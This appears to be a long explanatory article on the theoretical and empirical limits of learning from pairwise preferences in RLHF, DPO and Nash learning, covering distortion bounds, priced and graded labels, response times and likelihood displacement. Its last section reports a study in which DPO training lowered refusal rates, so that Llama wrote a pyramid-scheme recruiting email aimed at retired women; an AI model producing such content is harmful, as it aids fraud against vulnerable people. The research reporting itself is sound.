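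The proof assumes unlimited data, rival answers drawn at random from one distribution, and a reward model that can assign any reward to each answer. Under those conditions, the reward model in the three-prompt example assigns 0.47 to A, 0 to C and −0.47 to B. If the reference model uses the three strategies equally often and the penalty weight is 0.1, RLHF will train the model to use A 99% of the time, whether C is worth 0.9 or 0.1.

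A different voting rule wouldn't solve the problem, because A also beats each rival on two prompts out of three.

### How large can the loss be?

The main theorem in Zhao and colleagues' paper applies to any pretrained model and any training method that learns only from comparisons. It states that for some set of values, the trained model $M$ will fall well short of the best model $M^*$ that training could have produced:

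$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_q\big[u(q, M^*(q))\big]}{\mathbb{E}_q\big[u(q, M(q))\big]} \;\ge\; \Omega\big(\sqrt{m}\big)$$

Here $u(q, M(q))$ is the value of the model's answer to prompt $q$, and $m$ is the number of strategies. The symbol $\Omega$ means "at least some constant times", so the theorem describes how the loss grows, not its exact size.

The theorem assumes that training changes only which strategy the model uses for each prompt and doesn't create new strategies. It also assumes that possible prompts far outnumber both the strategies and the internal states that the model uses to tell prompts apart. The comparisons are unlimited and always correct. The result holds even if the values of the strategies add up to 1 for every prompt, so that no prompt counts more just because all its values are larger.

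The proof works as follows for a model with 100 strategies. The prompts fall into ten groups that the model can't tell apart. Strategy 1 ranks first for prompts in group 1, strategy 2 ranks first for prompts in group 2, and so on, with the other strategies in a fixed order. However the model uses these comparisons, it must use at least one of the ten top-ranked strategies, say strategy 7, no more than 10% of the time.

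The proof sets the values only at this point. In group 7, strategy 7 is worth almost 1 and every other strategy is worth almost 0. In the other nine groups, every strategy is worth about 0.01, with tiny differences that preserve the order. These values don't change any of the comparisons. The trained model's average is at most about $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.019$. A model that always used strategy 7 would average $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.109$, or 5.7 times as much. The full proof repeats this argument for each of the model's internal states.

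These are unusual conditions. For nine-tenths of the prompts, the choice of strategy hardly matters, yet those prompts have as much influence on the comparisons as the rest. The proof also assigns prompts to groups at random, so two wordings of the same question could need different strategies. Among real prompts, similar questions tend to need similar strategies, and a model can learn this. The theorem shows that comparisons can't guarantee a good result, and *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) also proves this using a different method. But the theorem doesn't show that ordinary training loses anything close to a factor of 5.7.

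### Can inconsistent choices reveal the missing information?

Annotators make mistakes, and these mistakes could help if the share of votes reflects how much better one answer is than the other, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Earlier theoretical work relied on this assumption to show that RLHF can find the best model.

Zhao and colleagues reply that it depends on how people's choices relate to the values. In the usual Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two values fixes the odds. A linear version uses the values themselves:

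$$p(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{u_1}{u_1 + u_2}$$

Only the ratio matters in this version.

| Values of the two answers | Usual version: first answer wins | Linear version: first answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 69% | 90% |
| 0.009 and 0.001 | 50.2% | 90% |

If people's choices follow the linear version, votes can't show whether the choice at a prompt matters a great deal or hardly at all. The paper proves that the worst-case loss then grows in proportion to $m$ rather than $\sqrt{m}$. The loss is larger despite the extra information because this theorem allows some prompts to matter more than others overall.

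A developer who sees only choices can't verify which version applies. Neither version fits trivial faults such as spelling mistakes, which nearly everyone votes against.

### Do comparisons discourage backtracking?

Zhao and colleagues think this problem helps explain why preference training has done less for reasoning than for following instructions. Their example is backtracking, in which a model stops partway through a solution to question or redo a step. Like strategy C, backtracking makes most answers slightly worse, by adding text, but prevents some serious mistakes. A model can't easily learn to backtrack only when necessary. The researchers had an AI model examine answers to ten problems from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and found that the vast majority of its backtracking served no purpose.

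They then tested whether an annotator would penalise backtracking. They took 50 questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, and 50 from the LiveBench benchmark, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash answer each one ten times. For each question, they picked two correct answers where possible, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro served as the annotator, with either detailed instructions modelled on OpenAI's for InstructGPT or a short request to pick the better answer.

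| Answers compared | Instructions | LiveBench: direct / backtracking preferred | MATH: direct / backtracking preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest direct, longest backtracking | Detailed | 52% / 41% | 78% / 22% |
| Shortest direct, longest backtracking | Short | 70% / 30% | 94% / 6% |
| Shortest of each kind | Detailed | 56% / 44% | 72% / 28% |
| Shortest of each kind | Short | 70% / 30% | 78% / 22% |

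The judge preferred the direct answer in every condition, so length probably wasn't the only reason. But both answers in each pair were correct, so the test left out the cases where backtracking is most useful. An annotator who checks the work would presumably prefer a correct answer with backtracking to a wrong one without it. The researchers also didn't test human annotators or train a model on these preferences. The experiment shows that comparisons can penalise backtracking when both answers are correct, but not that they penalise it overall.

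Developers could tell annotators not to penalise backtracking. That works only if they already know which habits they want to encourage.

### What if users want different things?

Zhao and colleagues' argument applies even if a single annotator judged every prompt. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies a separate problem, which arises even with one prompt when users disagree about the answers.

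Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and the goal is to maximize average utility. A method's distortion, a term from voting theory, is the worst-case ratio between the highest average utility any permitted model could achieve and the average utility of the model the method trains. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, users get half of the average utility that was possible.

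Each user chooses between answers according to their own Bradley-Terry model, so a user who assigns two answers utilities $u$ and $v$ picks the first with probability $\sigma(b(u-v))$. Here $b$ measures how consistently people choose the answer they value more. (The paper calls it β, which already stands for the penalty weight in RLHF.) If people choose the worst possible answer over the best one 1% of the time, $b$ is about 4.6.

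Suppose a prompt has 100 possible answers. For 19% of users, one special answer is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. For the other 81%, the special answer is worth 0 and the others are worth 0.1 each. With the value of $b$ above, the first group almost always chooses the special answer, while the second group rejects it only 61% of the time because the difference matters so little to them. As a result, every pair of answers splits the vote evenly.

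The special answer has an average utility of 0.19, compared with 0.08 for the others. But if each user makes only one comparison, the data consists entirely of coin flips, and no method can identify the special answer. More users won't help. By making the second group's utilities even smaller, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(b) = \frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}$$

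when there are many possible answers. For $b = 4.6$, this is 2.34.

#### RLHF, DPO and Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in a 2024 paper, achieves this limit. It treats training as a game between two models rather than giving each answer a reward. Each model tries to produce answers that people prefer to the other's. At the game's equilibrium, no permitted rival wins more than half the time on average. If preferences among three answers are circular and equally strong, the equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time.

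RLHF and Nash learning can reach different conclusions from the same choices. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Red wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6, so RLHF favours red. Three of the five prefer blue to red, so Nash learning picks blue. The rankings don't show which colour has the higher average utility. If the three barely prefer blue and the other two hate it, red has the higher average utility.

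The table gives the distortion of each method with unlimited comparisons. The last column covers the case where the trained model may move only a limited distance from the reference model.

| Method | No limit on drift | Limited drift |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least $D(b)$ | At least $D(b)$ |
| Nash learning | $D(b)$ | $D(b)$ |
| RLHF and DPO | More than $D(b)$, at most $D(b)^2$ | Can grow exponentially with $b$ |

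With $b = 4.6$ and no limit on drift, RLHF's distortion is therefore between 2.34 and 5.5. The upper bound assumes that the two answers in each pair are independent draws from the same distribution. If they aren't, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit.

Nash learning's guarantee follows from a short argument. When utilities lie between 0 and 1,

$$\sigma\big(b(u-v)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; b\,(L\,u - \ell\, v), \qquad L = \tfrac{1}{4}, \quad \ell = \frac{\sigma(b)-\tfrac12}{b}$$

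Let $U_N$ be the average utility of the Nash model and $U^*$ that of the best permitted model. The Nash model wins at least half its comparisons with the best model, so averaging over users gives $0 \le b(L\,U_N - \ell\,U^*)$, and therefore $U^*/U_N \le L/\ell = D(b)$. The bound for RLHF is squared because its proof must use the inequality twice, once for each of two answers compared with the other answers.

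RLHF's exponential losses come from a mismatch between the comparisons and the reference model. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C. Most comparisons involve C, but the reference model hardly ever gives C, and the limit on drift prevents the fine-tuned model from learning to. The reward model will mainly learn how A and B do against C, so it may rank A and B in the wrong order, even though they are the only answers the fine-tuned model can realistically give.

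All these guarantees get worse as choices become more consistent. $D(b)$ is 1.08 when $b$ is 1, and it grows without limit as $b$ increases. In this model, error-free comparisons are the least informative, because a user who always chooses the better answer doesn't show how much better it is.

### How much is lost in practice?

All these bounds describe worst cases, and RLHF's exponential losses now look avoidable. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards. It shows that this version's distortion grows only in proportion to $b$ when the compared answers come from the reference model. That matches the best possible growth rate, though not the exact factor. When the answers come from a different distribution, distortion in the typical case the paper studies is roughly proportional to $bB$, where $B$ limits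 the size of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency in the reference model's output.

This supports the usual advice to compare answers from the model being trained. It is less reassuring for developers who use public datasets of other models' answers. The logarithm is a sum over every word in the answer, so $B$ could be large for long answers.

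Repeated choices could recover some of the missing information about strength. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, consider users who compare the same two answers several times. If a user picks the first answer with probability $p$, the difference between its utilities is

$$u - v = \frac{1}{b}\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k}$$

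The term $p^k$ is the probability that a user picks the first answer $k$ times in a row, so $d$ choices per user are enough to estimate the first $d$ terms. The remaining terms shrink exponentially, so to detect a gap of $\Delta$ in average utility, a developer needs a number of choices per user that grows only with $\log(1/\Delta)$.

In the example with 100 answers, asking each user to make the same comparison three times begins to distinguish the special answer from the others. About 22.9% of users would choose it over a given rival all three times, while 18.7% would choose the rival all three times. But this assumes that $b$ is known and the same for everyone. It also assumes that each choice is independent of the last, although people may remember what they chose. Few datasets contain repeated comparisons. Aiyer and Shao note that Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models'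 answers, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in January 2024, an average of fewer than three per user.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) comes closest to measuring the loss. The researchers started with ratings so that they could calculate how much was lost by using comparisons. In one study, 3,369 people had rated four coffees. The researchers turned each person's ratings into a single error-free comparison, ran Nash learning on these, and checked the result against the ratings of people held out from training, both for the whole population and for five overlapping groups, such as people who work from home. In a second study, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing sixteen personas.

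| Average distortion for the worst-served group | Coffee | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| No training: every option equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| Nash learning for everyone together | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Method that knows users' groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |

The theory gives no guarantee with error-free comparisons, but the losses among coffee drinkers were modest. The worst-served group had a distortion of 1.28, which means its best fixed mix of coffees would have given it 28% higher average utility. The average loss across the whole population can't have been larger, because that population counted as one of the groups. However, training on everyone's comparisons left the worst-served group further from its best mix than no training did. Most of that loss disappeared when the method could give different groups different coffees, still using only comparisons.

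These tests were small, with four or six options, and didn't include RLHF. A tight limit on drift also restricted how much any method could gain or lose. Brodkey and colleagues measured disagreement between users, so they didn't test Zhao and colleagues' problem of sharing strategies between prompts.

RLHF's success with instruction following suggests that this second problem is often mild. A model that does what the user asks will usually win on most prompts, so the strategy with the most wins is also the best overall. But developers often measure success by asking people to compare two models' answers, which has the same limitation as the training data. In the three-prompt example, people would prefer A's answers to C's two times out of three, so the test would also wrongly favor A.

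A better test would use tasks with meaningful scores, such as the share of a program's tests that pass. Researchers could train one copy of a model on the scores and another on comparisons derived from them, then measure both by their average score. Christiano and colleagues did something similar in 2017 with simulated robots, and comparisons worked better than scores. However, they generally compared clips that started from different situations, which helps place those situations on a common scale. Preference datasets for language models only compare answers that share a prompt.

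If the loss is large, removing it may not require a score for every answer. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that the number of numerical judgments needed to keep distortion below a constant grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of candidates. They suggest that annotators could flag especially poor answers or record how strongly they prefer one answer to another.

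## Can annotators say how much better one answer is?

Preference data counts each improvement as one win, whether a model stops giving dangerous medical advice or corrects a spelling mistake. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Parker Whitfill and Stewy Slocum of MIT begin with a similar case. Model A's answer to a medical question is better by 100 units, while model B's answers to two other prompts are better by 0.2 units each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but model A is far more useful. Whitfill and Slocum propose asking annotators how much they would pay for the better answer.

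### What a win leaves out

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that learns only from the order of answers can always find the model a developer most prefers. Suppose one model is better on a first prompt, another is better on a second, and two developers disagree about which prompt matters more. The developers agree on which answer to each prompt is better, so their comparisons are identical, and any such method must give them the same model. One developer therefore gets the model they like less, however many comparisons they collect. Unlike Zhao and colleagues' theorem, this one doesn't show how large the loss can be.

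The researchers also looked for trade-offs between prompts in an ordinary DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27 of the 100 validation examples they tracked ended with a higher loss than they started with, which happens only if training has favoured the rejected answer. Some of these examples may be real trade-offs, but others may have doubtful labels.

Vote shares don't settle which improvement matters more, because nearly everyone would reject the spelling mistake and the medical error alike. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, describe a further problem. If choices are noisier for some prompts than for others, the share of votes depends on

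$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{q(x)}\right)$$

where $q(x)$ is the amount of noise for that prompt. A gap of 1 with noise of 1 gives 73%, and so does a gap of 10 with noise of 10. A mild preference about style can therefore produce the same vote as a hard medical question on which a lot depends.

Most datasets don't contain a usable vote share anyway, because with one label per pair, the observed share is always 0% or 100%. Comparisons with other answers seldom help, because 6,764 of the 6,765 prompts in the HelpSteer2 training data that Khorasani and colleagues used have only one distinct pair. A reward model learns that some preferences are closer than others by pooling similar pairs from different prompts, but it still recovers only how often people choose an answer, not how much the choice matters.

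### Putting a price on the better answer

Whitfill and Slocum's annotators put the answer they prefer on top and enter the most they would pay to get it instead of the other one. Economists call this amount willingness to pay.

The researchers then divide each annotator's amounts by that person's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the amounts vary. If the standard deviation is \$10 for one annotator and \$1 for another, then \$20 from the first and \$2 from the second both become 2.

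Finally, they train the reward model to match these numbers. Let $w_i$ be the normalised amount for replacing answer $y_i$ with the better answer $y_i'$. The loss is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(r_\phi(x_i,y_i') - r_\phi(x_i,y_i) - w_i\big)^2$$

For the egg question, suppose the annotator's normalised price for A over B is 2. If the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1, the gap is too small by 1 and the loss is 1. The loss falls to zero when the gap reaches 2 and, unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, rises again if the gap grows further.

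The DPO-style version puts the implied rewards in place of the estimated ones:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(x_i,y_i') - \beta\log\rho_\theta(x_i,y_i) - w_i\big)^2$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a spelling correction valued at 0.1 requires the odds of the better answer to rise by a factor of $e^1$, or 2.7. A medical correction valued at 2 requires a factor of $e^{20}$, about 485 million. When a model can't make both changes in full, training penalizes it far more for neglecting the medical correction.

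The researchers prove that reward-model training of this kind always leads to the best available model if there are enough accurate prices. The proof assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same to the annotator.

### How good are the prices?

Five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, priced over 25,000 pairs from Anthropic's conversation data and Chatbot Arena. The resulting dataset, CardinalPrefs, is public. The annotators, who earned about $15 an hour, said that adding a price took roughly 6% to 10% longer than only choosing the better answer.

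Some of the prices make obvious sense. When a user asked about common data structures, one answer listed several and the other consisted only of "#NAME?", which looks like a spreadsheet error. The normalised price for the first answer was 6.34. When both answers adequately explained the term "nuclear family", the normalised price was 0.13.

To test whether the prices contained more than noise, Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on them and another on the order alone. On held-out pairs, the first model's squared error in predicting the prices was 55.92% lower. But a model trained on prices learns how large they typically are, which could reduce its error even if it couldn't tell an important pair from a trivial one. A correlation between predicted and actual prices would be more informative.

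The researchers also argue that the prices contradict the Bradley-Terry model because they don't follow a logistic distribution. But that model describes the noise in a choice between two given answers, not how the gaps are distributed across a dataset.

Reliability is the larger concern. Only one person priced each training pair, so there are no other prices to average out a careless one. On a small separate set, the annotators agreed about 67% of the time, but that figure doesn't distinguish agreement on which answer was better from agreement on price.

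### Do prices train better models?

Whitfill and Slocum ran three experiments. In the first, annotators judged two models that differed on only three prompts. They compared and priced the answers to each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. Training consisted of finding the best mix of the two models. In 401 trials, training on prices favoured the annotator's preferred model 90.3% of the time, against 83.3% for training on the order alone. The two methods disagreed in 48 trials, and there the price-based method was right in 92% and the ordinary one in 33%. (Ties counted as right for both.)

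This is the paper's most direct evidence because it measures preferences between whole models. It also shows that order alone was usually enough. The researchers piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one with promising results, which may have inflated the difference.

The second experiment used a reward model in place of people. One version of a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on the exact reward gap between answers, and another only on which answer scored higher. By the same reward model's scores, the version trained on exact gaps improved 50% more, and it was better after 2,000 steps than the other version was after 14,000. Most of the advantage was on pairs with medium or large gaps. The result shows how much perfect strength labels could help, but labels from people are imperfect.

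In the third experiment, the researchers trained the same kind of model on CardinalPrefs. The first five rows show how often each model favoured the better answer in held-out pairs.

| Measure | Trained on order | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, equal weight | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as judged by Claude | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
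| Differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard, matches won | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Consistent with the theory, prices barely changed how many pairs each model got right, but they shifted its successes towards the more important pairs. The Arena-Hard result is 55% more wins, or about two extra per hundred matches. On each of three tests of knowledge and reasoning, the models scored within half a point of each other.

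But both models were close to guessing on the full set of pairs, and the results depended heavily on the penalty weight $\beta$. With $\beta$ at 0.01 instead of 0.1, the price-trained model favoured the better answer 65.0% of the time and the other model did so 50.0% of the time. At 0.25 both fell to 34.0%, well below chance. The style figures match six and five correct answers out of nine, so that group may have been tiny. The paper gives no margins of error for this experiment, so a gap of two or three points is weak evidence.

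### What is a hypothetical dollar worth?

The annotators didn't actually pay, and they had no use for most of the answers they priced. Whitfill and Slocum cite evidence from experimental economics that stated and real payments usually don't differ greatly. The normalisation removes the error if everyone overstates what they would pay by the same proportion, but not if people overstate more for some improvements than for others, for example because a high price for medical safety seems like the responsible answer.

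Normalising also adjusts for rich annotators being willing to pay more than poor ones, by assuming that everyone's prices should vary equally. If one annotator happens to receive more pairs with serious errors, dividing by their larger standard deviation makes those errors look less serious. Normalising similarly understates the preferences of an annotator who really does care more than others about the quality of answers. The dataset also mixes two kinds of label, because some annotators gave values relative to a reference improvement instead of amounts of money.

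A price can't reflect an error that the annotator doesn't notice. Someone who misses a wrong dose will pay nothing to correct it, and may pay for the wrong answer if it is more polished.

Prices also don't show whether either answer is good, because they still describe only the difference between the two. An annotator might pay the same to improve an answer from a 1 to a 2 as from an 8 to a 9. Prices can help a developer decide which improvements to prioritise, but not whether an answer is good enough to show users.

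### "Slightly better" and "much better"

Graded labels are easier to collect, and Nvidia's annotators already give them, but they are hard to interpret. The margin and scaled losses code "much better" as 3 and "slightly better" as 1, but nobody has shown that the first difference in quality is three times as large as the second.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, let the reward model learn the spacing instead. They divide the line of possible reward gaps at cut-points $\zeta_1 < \zeta_2 < \zeta_3$ and estimate these along with the rewards. For a gap $s$, the probability of the label "slightly better" is

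$$p(\text{slightly better}) = \sigma(\zeta_2 - s) - \sigma(\zeta_1 - s)$$

For example, with cut-points at 0.5, 1.5 and 3, a gap of 1 produces "slightly better" 24% of the time and "much better" 12% of the time. A gap of 3 produces "slightly better" 11% of the time and "much better" 50% of the time.

On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, the trained model predicted the exact label, out of seven, for 29.7% and came within one level for 72.5%. Ordinary reward models with cut-points fitted after training reached at most 16.1% and 48.7%. In one comparison on RewardBench, the new method made 35% fewer errors than plain Bradley-Terry training (282 versus 433). Compared with existing methods that use graded labels, though, its best version had the highest RewardBench average in only three of six combinations of dataset and starting model.

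Graded labels do give a developer some information about reliability. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the researchers used only the "much better" ones to test their models.

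Khorasani and colleagues tested whether strength labels predict another person's judgment, using pairs from HelpSteer3, Nvidia's successor to HelpSteer2. They held out one annotator's label at a time and compared it with the rest. When the remaining annotators all slightly preferred the same answer, the held-out annotator agreed with them 96.4% of the time. When they preferred it more strongly, agreement was 100%. Part of this difference may be an artefact of filtering. If Nvidia dropped every set of labels that spanned more than two points, as it did for HelpSteer2, then whenever two annotators both said "better", no third annotator in the set could have preferred the other answer.

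Even if preference strength is linked to reliability, strong preferences may not concern important differences. In the same study, margins based on strength labels barely improved on ordinary DPO. The full method won 65% to 68% of its matches against DPO on HelpSteer3, as judged by a reward model, but it also corrected for answer length and learned a separate noise level for each prompt. There is still a theoretical reason to keep finer labels such as "slightly better" and "tied". *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* proves that they make a reward model less prone to fitting noise if labels are right on average across annotators.

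*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) avoids the scale by having GPT-4.1 compare two preference pairs and pick the one with the stronger preference. A developer could use this to learn that the medical correction is a bigger improvement than the spelling correction, even though they answer different prompts. However, GPT-4.1's instructions were to treat a preference as weak if the two answers are very similar, so a preference between answers that differ only in the dose of a drug would count as weak.

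### Does a quick choice mean a strong preference?

How long annotators take to choose can also indicate how strongly they prefer an answer. Psychologists have found that people decide faster when they strongly prefer one option, and *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) used response times to learn preferences from fewer questions.

The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model. A person gathers noisy evidence about two options until the total reaches a threshold for one of them. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the reward gap, so a large gap leads to a quick choice. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a simple version in which, with the threshold set to 1,

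$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y]}{\mathbb{E}[T]}$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if the person chooses the first option and −1 otherwise, and $T$ is the decision time. The table shows the model's predictions, with time in arbitrary units.

| Reward gap | Better option chosen | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 6 | 99.999% | 0.17 |

A developer would need thousands of votes to distinguish the last two rows by choices alone, but people decide twice as fast in the last row. Response times therefore help most where choices are nearly unanimous, since those choices give the least information about strength of preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) extends the idea to annotators who disagree. If each annotator has their own speed of drift, the average drift gives the average utility, which can't be estimated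 from anonymous choices alone.

Sawarni and colleagues estimated rewards more accurately when they used decision times. But in their experiments, a computer generated both the choices and the times from the same drift-diffusion model, even for a set of real images. The results confirm the mathematics but don't show that annotators behave as the model describes.

This method is hard to apply to long answers. It relies on decision time, but CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators needed seven minutes for a comparison and presumably spent most of that reading. The method also fails on the example that began this section. An annotator can spot a spelling mistake in a second but may need several minutes to check a medical claim, so the more important correction would look like the weaker preference.

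### Strength from agreement

In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) used MultiPref, which has four human judgments for each pair, to test stated preference strength, decision time and annotator agreement.

Their method uses only the order of the signals. It ranks a small group of comparisons from strongest to weakest signal and trains the reward model to give the stronger ones larger reward gaps between the two answers. For decision time and stated strength, each group came from a single annotator, so a fast reader's times were never compared with a slow reader's. With only one comparison in a group, the method reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss.

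| Signal of strength | Result on RewardBench 2, compared with Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the four annotators | 3.0 points higher |
| Stated strength | 0.6 points higher, not statistically significant |
| Decision time | No benefit |

When agreement was the signal, the reward model needed about 30% fewer pairs to match ordinary training. Decision time failed as a signal, but that result isn't conclusive, because MultiPref's annotators also had to explain and categorise their choices, and the recorded times probably include that work. In simulations with cleaner times, the method matched ordinary training with 61% to 83% of the data. Stated strength was also at a disadvantage, because a ranking needs both clear and slight preferences from the same person, and the labels were unevenly split.

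A developer who already pays several people to judge each pair can measure their agreement at no extra cost. But agreement is only a coarse vote share, and four annotators would agree about the spelling mistake as readily as about the medical error. The gain on RewardBench 2 doesn't show that agreement avoids this problem, because the benchmark mainly tests whether a reward model ranks the best answer first. A model could do very well on it while treating both corrections as equally important.

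## What happens to a model trained only on the gap between two answers?

The DPO loss depends only on how much training has raised the probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one. A model can therefore lower its loss while becoming less likely to give the chosen answer, as long as the probability of the rejected answer falls by a larger factor.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. Before training, the chosen answer has a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −52. After training, they have −60 and −80. Their implied rewards are $0.1 \times (-10) = -1.0$ and $0.1 \times (-28) = -2.8$, so the loss is

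$$-\log\sigma\big(-1.0-(-2.8)\big) = -\log\sigma(1.8) = 0.15$$

The chosen answer is now about 22,000 ($e^{10}$) times less likely than before training, even though the drop in loss from 0.69 to 0.15 suggests that training went well. The gap would also be 1.8, and the loss 0.15, if the chosen answer's log-probability had risen to −40 and the rejected answer's had fallen to −60.

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) points out that reducing the rejected answer's probability to zero minimises the DPO loss almost regardless of the chosen answer's probability. The loss is also more sensitive to changes in the probability of the less likely answer. If the chosen answer has a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, lowering the rejected answer's probability by 0.01 reduces the loss about four times as much as raising the chosen answer's by the same amount.

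### Where does the lost probability go?

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for cases where the loss falls but the chosen answers become less likely on average. The paper calls this benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

If both of the compared answers lose probability, other answers must gain it, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three answers, A, B and C, which start with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The only comparison ranks B above A. Suppose training leaves A at 0.1 and B at 0.2. The loss has fallen because B is now twice as likely as A, but C has risen to 0.7, although nobody has judged it.

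Lowering both answers' scores equally would be harmless in a separate reward model. In DPO, though, an answer's implied reward depends on its probability, so lowering both rewards makes other answers more likely.

For long answers, the exact text in the dataset loses a negligible amount of probability. A log-probability of −50 is a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, so the model would almost never have written that answer word for word. The update matters because it also changes the probability of similar texts. If the chosen answer is a refusal, lowering its probability could make refusals in general rarer.

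### Why do similar answers make it worse?

Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, which are the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to make each answer more likely. A small DPO step moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$. The chosen answer's log-probability then changes in proportion to

$$(g_w-g_l)\cdot g_w = \|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l$$

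The first term comes from raising the probability of the chosen answer, and the second from lowering the probability of the rejected one. If the answers have little in common, the second term is close to zero and the chosen answer becomes more likely. If they have a lot in common, lowering the probability of the rejected answer also lowers that of the chosen one, and the second term can outweigh the first, making the chosen answer less likely.

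*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that $g_w\cdot g_l$ was positive for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs. One pair consists of "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" and the same sentence without "the protagonist" and "a".

Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts which pairs cause displacement. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the internal vectors that the model computes as it processes each answer. The score is

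$$\text{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

This score has the same form as the expression above, with the sign reversed. The researchers sorted UltraFeedback pairs by score and trained models on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The chosen answers lost more probability in sets with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring sets. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement, so the relevant similarity isn't simply shared wording.

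### Fewer refusals after training on refusals

In a first experiment, Razin and colleagues had models say in one word whether they agreed with a statement. They then trained each model on a single prompt, with "No" as the chosen answer and "Never" as the rejected one. In OLMo-1B, a small open model, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest. After five training steps, "Yes" had gained the most probability. The two negative words share much of their meaning, and subtracting one word's vector from the other's can leave a direction that favours the opposite answer. But by step 25, nearly all the probability had moved to other forms of "no", such as one with a space in front.

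The second experiment used more realistic training. The researchers tried to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, to refuse more of them. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the chosen answer. Otherwise, the chosen answer was the one that a small reward model scored higher. For more than 70% of prompts, both answers were refusals.

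Gemma refused 80.5% of the training prompts before DPO and 54.8% afterward, while Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on prompts held out from training. For example, Llama originally gave two almost identical refusals to a prompt for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but after training it wrote the email.

Further runs changed either the data or the loss:

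| Training | Change in chosen log-probability, Gemma | Change in chosen log-probability, Llama | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO plus imitation of the chosen answer | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose most |
| DPO on other models' answers, labelled by people | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

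The harm came from the data and the loss together. The loss was safe on pairs with clearer differences, and adding a term to it made it safe on the original pairs too. Most of the original pairs recorded a trivial preference between two good answers, and a "both good" label would have let the developer leave them out. Filtering helped only when the researchers discarded at least 85% of the pairs, which would be expensive if people had labelled them.

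The third row also shows that a fall in the chosen answer's probability isn't always harmful. After training on the filtered data, the models were still far less likely to give the chosen refusals, but they refused more often overall, presumably because other refusals became more likely.

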